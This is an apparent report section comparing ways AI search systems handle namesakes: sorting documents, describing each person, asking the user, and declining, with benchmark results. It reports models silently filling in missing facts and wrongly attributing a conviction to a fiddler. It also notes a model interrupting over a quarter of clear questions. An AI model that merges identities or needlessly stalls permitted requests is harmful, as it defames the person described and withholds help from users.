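| Remedy | What the system does | Main cost | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting documents | Groups pages by person and writes from one group at a time | Extra model calls | A page lacks the details needed to identify its subject |
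| Describing each namesake | Gives each person a separate passage with a distinguishing label | A longer answer | The search missed one of them |
| Asking | Lets the user choose the person before it answers | The user's time | A page about someone else gets into the answer anyway |
| Declining | Gives no answer, or leaves out a doubtful claim | Lost information | The model doesn't notice that it should decline |

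A system can combine these. It might sort the documents, find three people and ask the user which one to describe.

### Sorting documents by person

The AmbigDocs results showed that models read one document well but have trouble combining several. Sorting takes advantage of this, and it resembles the image methods that give each person a separate region of the picture.

The debate method that Wang and colleagues tested on AmbigDocs comes close to this. It gives each document to a separate copy of the model, which answers from that document alone. Another copy, the aggregator, reads all the answers and decides which ones conflict and which concern different people. The other copies then receive its summary and can defend or revise their answers. In one example, one document gives Michael Jordan's birth year as 1963 and another gives 1956. The aggregator keeps both years because the first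 belongs to the basketball player and the second to a professor, but it rejects 1998, which comes from a false document.

With GPT-4o-mini, this method raised the share of fully correct answers on AmbigDocs by 11.5 percentage points compared with putting all the documents in one prompt. However, five documents and three rounds of debate take 18 model calls instead of one, unless the copies agree early. A single round might be a reasonable compromise, since on a separate test with false documents, the aggregator accounted for 19 points of accuracy and the extra rounds for only 5.3.

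The method sorts answers at the end rather than pages at the start, and its scoring ignores names. The results therefore support keeping documents apart but don't show how many merged biographies this would prevent.

Sorting can also make an error harder to spot. If a page about the wrong Jeffery Battle got into the professor's group, nothing would flag the mistake when the model wrote its answer. To help prevent this, the sorting step would have to use details such as a middle name, an employer or a date, and leave out any page with too few of them.

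### Describing each namesake separately

A model can avoid choosing between namesakes by covering them all, as GPT-4 did with the two Senator Grundys. This is usually practical, since nearly half of the questions that Lee and colleagues wrote for AmbigDocs had only two answers, and just 4% had more than five. Sample answers that named each person helped GPT-4 cover them all, while the single-person samples in AmbigBio did not.

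The search is a bigger obstacle. When Lee and colleagues replaced the documents known to contain the answers with the top five from a search, the model needed only 1.2 of the five on average. GPT-4's score for giving answers with full names fell from 0.47 to 0.27. A model can't describe a namesake the search didn't find, and the reader may assume the list is complete.

Models also favor whichever document comes first. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, gave seven models, including GPT-5, 1,000 sets of about three documents each, with each set covering different people or things with the same name. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first document had 69% of the influence on the answer, compared with about a third if the influence were split evenly. Shuffling the documents didn't help, because whichever came first still dominated.

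Yang and colleagues reduced this bias without retraining. They recorded the model's internal numbers when it read each document alone and when it read them all together, then shifted the numbers from the joint reading towards the average of those from the separate readings. On a scale from 0 (the model uses every document equally) to 100 (one document has all the influence), Llama's score fell from 41.5 to 30.8. GPT-5 scored 26.1 without this adjustment.

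Balance doesn't prevent merging. A biography that took its first half from one Dick Hanley's life and its second half from the other's could get a perfect balance score. Pushing the model toward balance makes it less likely to leave somebody out, but the answer still has to make clear which person each fact is about.

### Asking which person the user means

Asking the user which person they mean supplies the information missing from "Helen Marsh was born in". *mimeo*, the tool that collects a public figure's work, uses one web search and one model call to check whether a name is ambiguous. If it is, the tool asks the user to pick a person. If no user is present, it stops and prints the setting needed to specify the person.

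Without instructions to do so, older models rarely respond to an ambiguous question with a clarifying question. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. Some were ambiguous because of a shared name, such as "Who is Ben Stone?" When the researchers asked whether each question was ambiguous, most models correctly identified many of the ambiguous ones, often 60% to 80%. When the researchers gave them only the questions, the Claude models requested clarification most often, but for only about 5% of the ambiguous ones.

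Many of the models also called clear questions ambiguous, so their ability to recognize ambiguity is less impressive than it looks. Models asked for clarification even less often when the prompt included relevant passages, which is more worrying for search summaries. Su and Cardie think the passages act as a sign that the question has an answer, although the passages could have shown the model that it has several.

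At least one newer model does sometimes ask users to clarify an ambiguous name. In *Who Gets Named*, Żatuchin (2026) sent four models requests such as "Who's the best real estate agent in Warsaw?" GPT-5.6 Sol replied to 140 of its 600 requests by asking which Warsaw, Dublin or Amsterdam the user meant. The other three models never did. These questions were about places, not people, and many were probably unnecessary, since most people who ask about Warsaw presumably mean the Polish capital.

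The IBM paper *A Small Model Asks Better* (He, Popa and Danilevsky, 2026) measured both kinds of mistake by testing models on 383 conversations, some with retrieved documents. Some of the clear questions looked ambiguous, but the user had already said what they meant earlier in the conversation. For example, a user who has said "I work in the Northeast division" asks about "this division".

| System | Ambiguous questions it caught (%) | Plainly clear questions it let through (%) | Clear but ambiguous-looking questions it let through (%) |
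|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.1 | 90.5 | 92.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.3 | 72.5 | 48.1 |
| IBM's small checker | 91.3 | 99.5 | 96.2 |

GPT-4o missed about half of the ambiguous questions, while GPT-5.6 Sol interrupted more than a quarter of the clear ones. The checker is a separate model with only three billion parameters, which He and colleagues trained on 3,509 similar examples. It can run once before the search and again before the main model answers, without changing the main model.

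These results suggest that a system can ask for clarification when it needs to without questioning every user. But the test examples came from the same process as the training examples, and many concerned credit cards, restaurant chains or languages instead of people. The checker's questions also left out about one in seven of the right options, on average. A user who doesn't see the right Helen Marsh on the list might pick the wrong one or assume that the system has no information about her.

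He and colleagues base the form of the question on the number of options. If there are two or three, the system gives a short answer for each and asks which one the user meant. If there are four to eight, it only lists them, and if there are more than eight, it asks an open question. The approach for two or three options would suit many cases where people share a name, since a user who recognizes the right person already has an answer and doesn't need to reply.

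### Declining to answer

A model can decline to answer when it has no good way to tell which person a fact belongs to. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which tests whether models decline when they should, counts a response as declining if it refuses or points out a problem with the question. A single confident answer to an unclear request doesn't count.

Models aren't good at declining to answer when a request leaves out facts they need. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), a paper about people who use chatbots in place of lawyers, cites one study in which, 41.1% of the time, models silently filled in facts that the request had left out. It also cites AbstentionBench, which found that extra training in reasoning made models 24% worse at declining, on average. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that training can also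 make models better at declining, but that changes the model itself.

Shared names are particularly hard to handle because a familiar name can suppress a model's default refusal, as it did in Claude 3.5 Haiku. So an obscure person with a celebrity's name might get the least protection. A fixed rule outside the model would be more dependable. For example, the system could decline to answer whenever the retrieved pages describe more than one person and the request doesn't say which one it means.

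### When is a question worth the user's time?

People use search summaries to save time, so a system that keeps asking questions or refusing to answer is much less useful. Lee and colleagues accept part of this objection. They write that if one namesake is much more likely than the others, a best guess can be more useful than no answer. For example, most people who ask where Michael Jordan was born mean the basketball player, not the professor.

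The reply is that the cost of a wrong guess depends on the claim. Let $p$ be the chance that the system has the right person, $C$ the harm if it is wrong and $Q$ the cost of asking. If the user's reply would settle the matter, asking is better when

$$(1-p)\,C > Q$$

Suppose $p$ is 95% and asking a question does one unit of harm by annoying the user. If a wrong birthplace does 10 units of harm, the expected harm from guessing is 0.5 units, so the system should answer. If wrongly attributing a conviction does 10,000 units of harm, the expected harm from guessing is 500 units, so the system should ask. With these invented figures, the system could state a birthplace when it was 90% sure of the person, but would have to be 99.99% sure before mentioning a conviction.

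A mistaken answer harms the person it describes rather than the user who asked. Ashley MacIsaac lost a concert because of a summary that other people had read. A company that judges its product only by user satisfaction will therefore tend to let its model guess too often.

Withholding a conviction whenever the match is doubtful also has drawbacks, because it could hide a childminder's real conviction from a parent who needs to know about it. The system could instead say that someone with the same name has a conviction and that it couldn't establish whether this person is the childminder. That would still cast suspicion on an innocent childminder, but it would tell the parent what to check.

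Asking users which person they meant would have done little to help MacIsaac. The residents of Sipekne'katik would have chosen the fiddler, and Google's system might still have used articles about the other man to describe him. James Keene and the Aachen doctor had no known namesake to ask about. In all three cases, the system needed to check whom each page was about before it wrote about a crime. It could limit that check to serious accusations, so that a request for a birthplace would take no longer than before.
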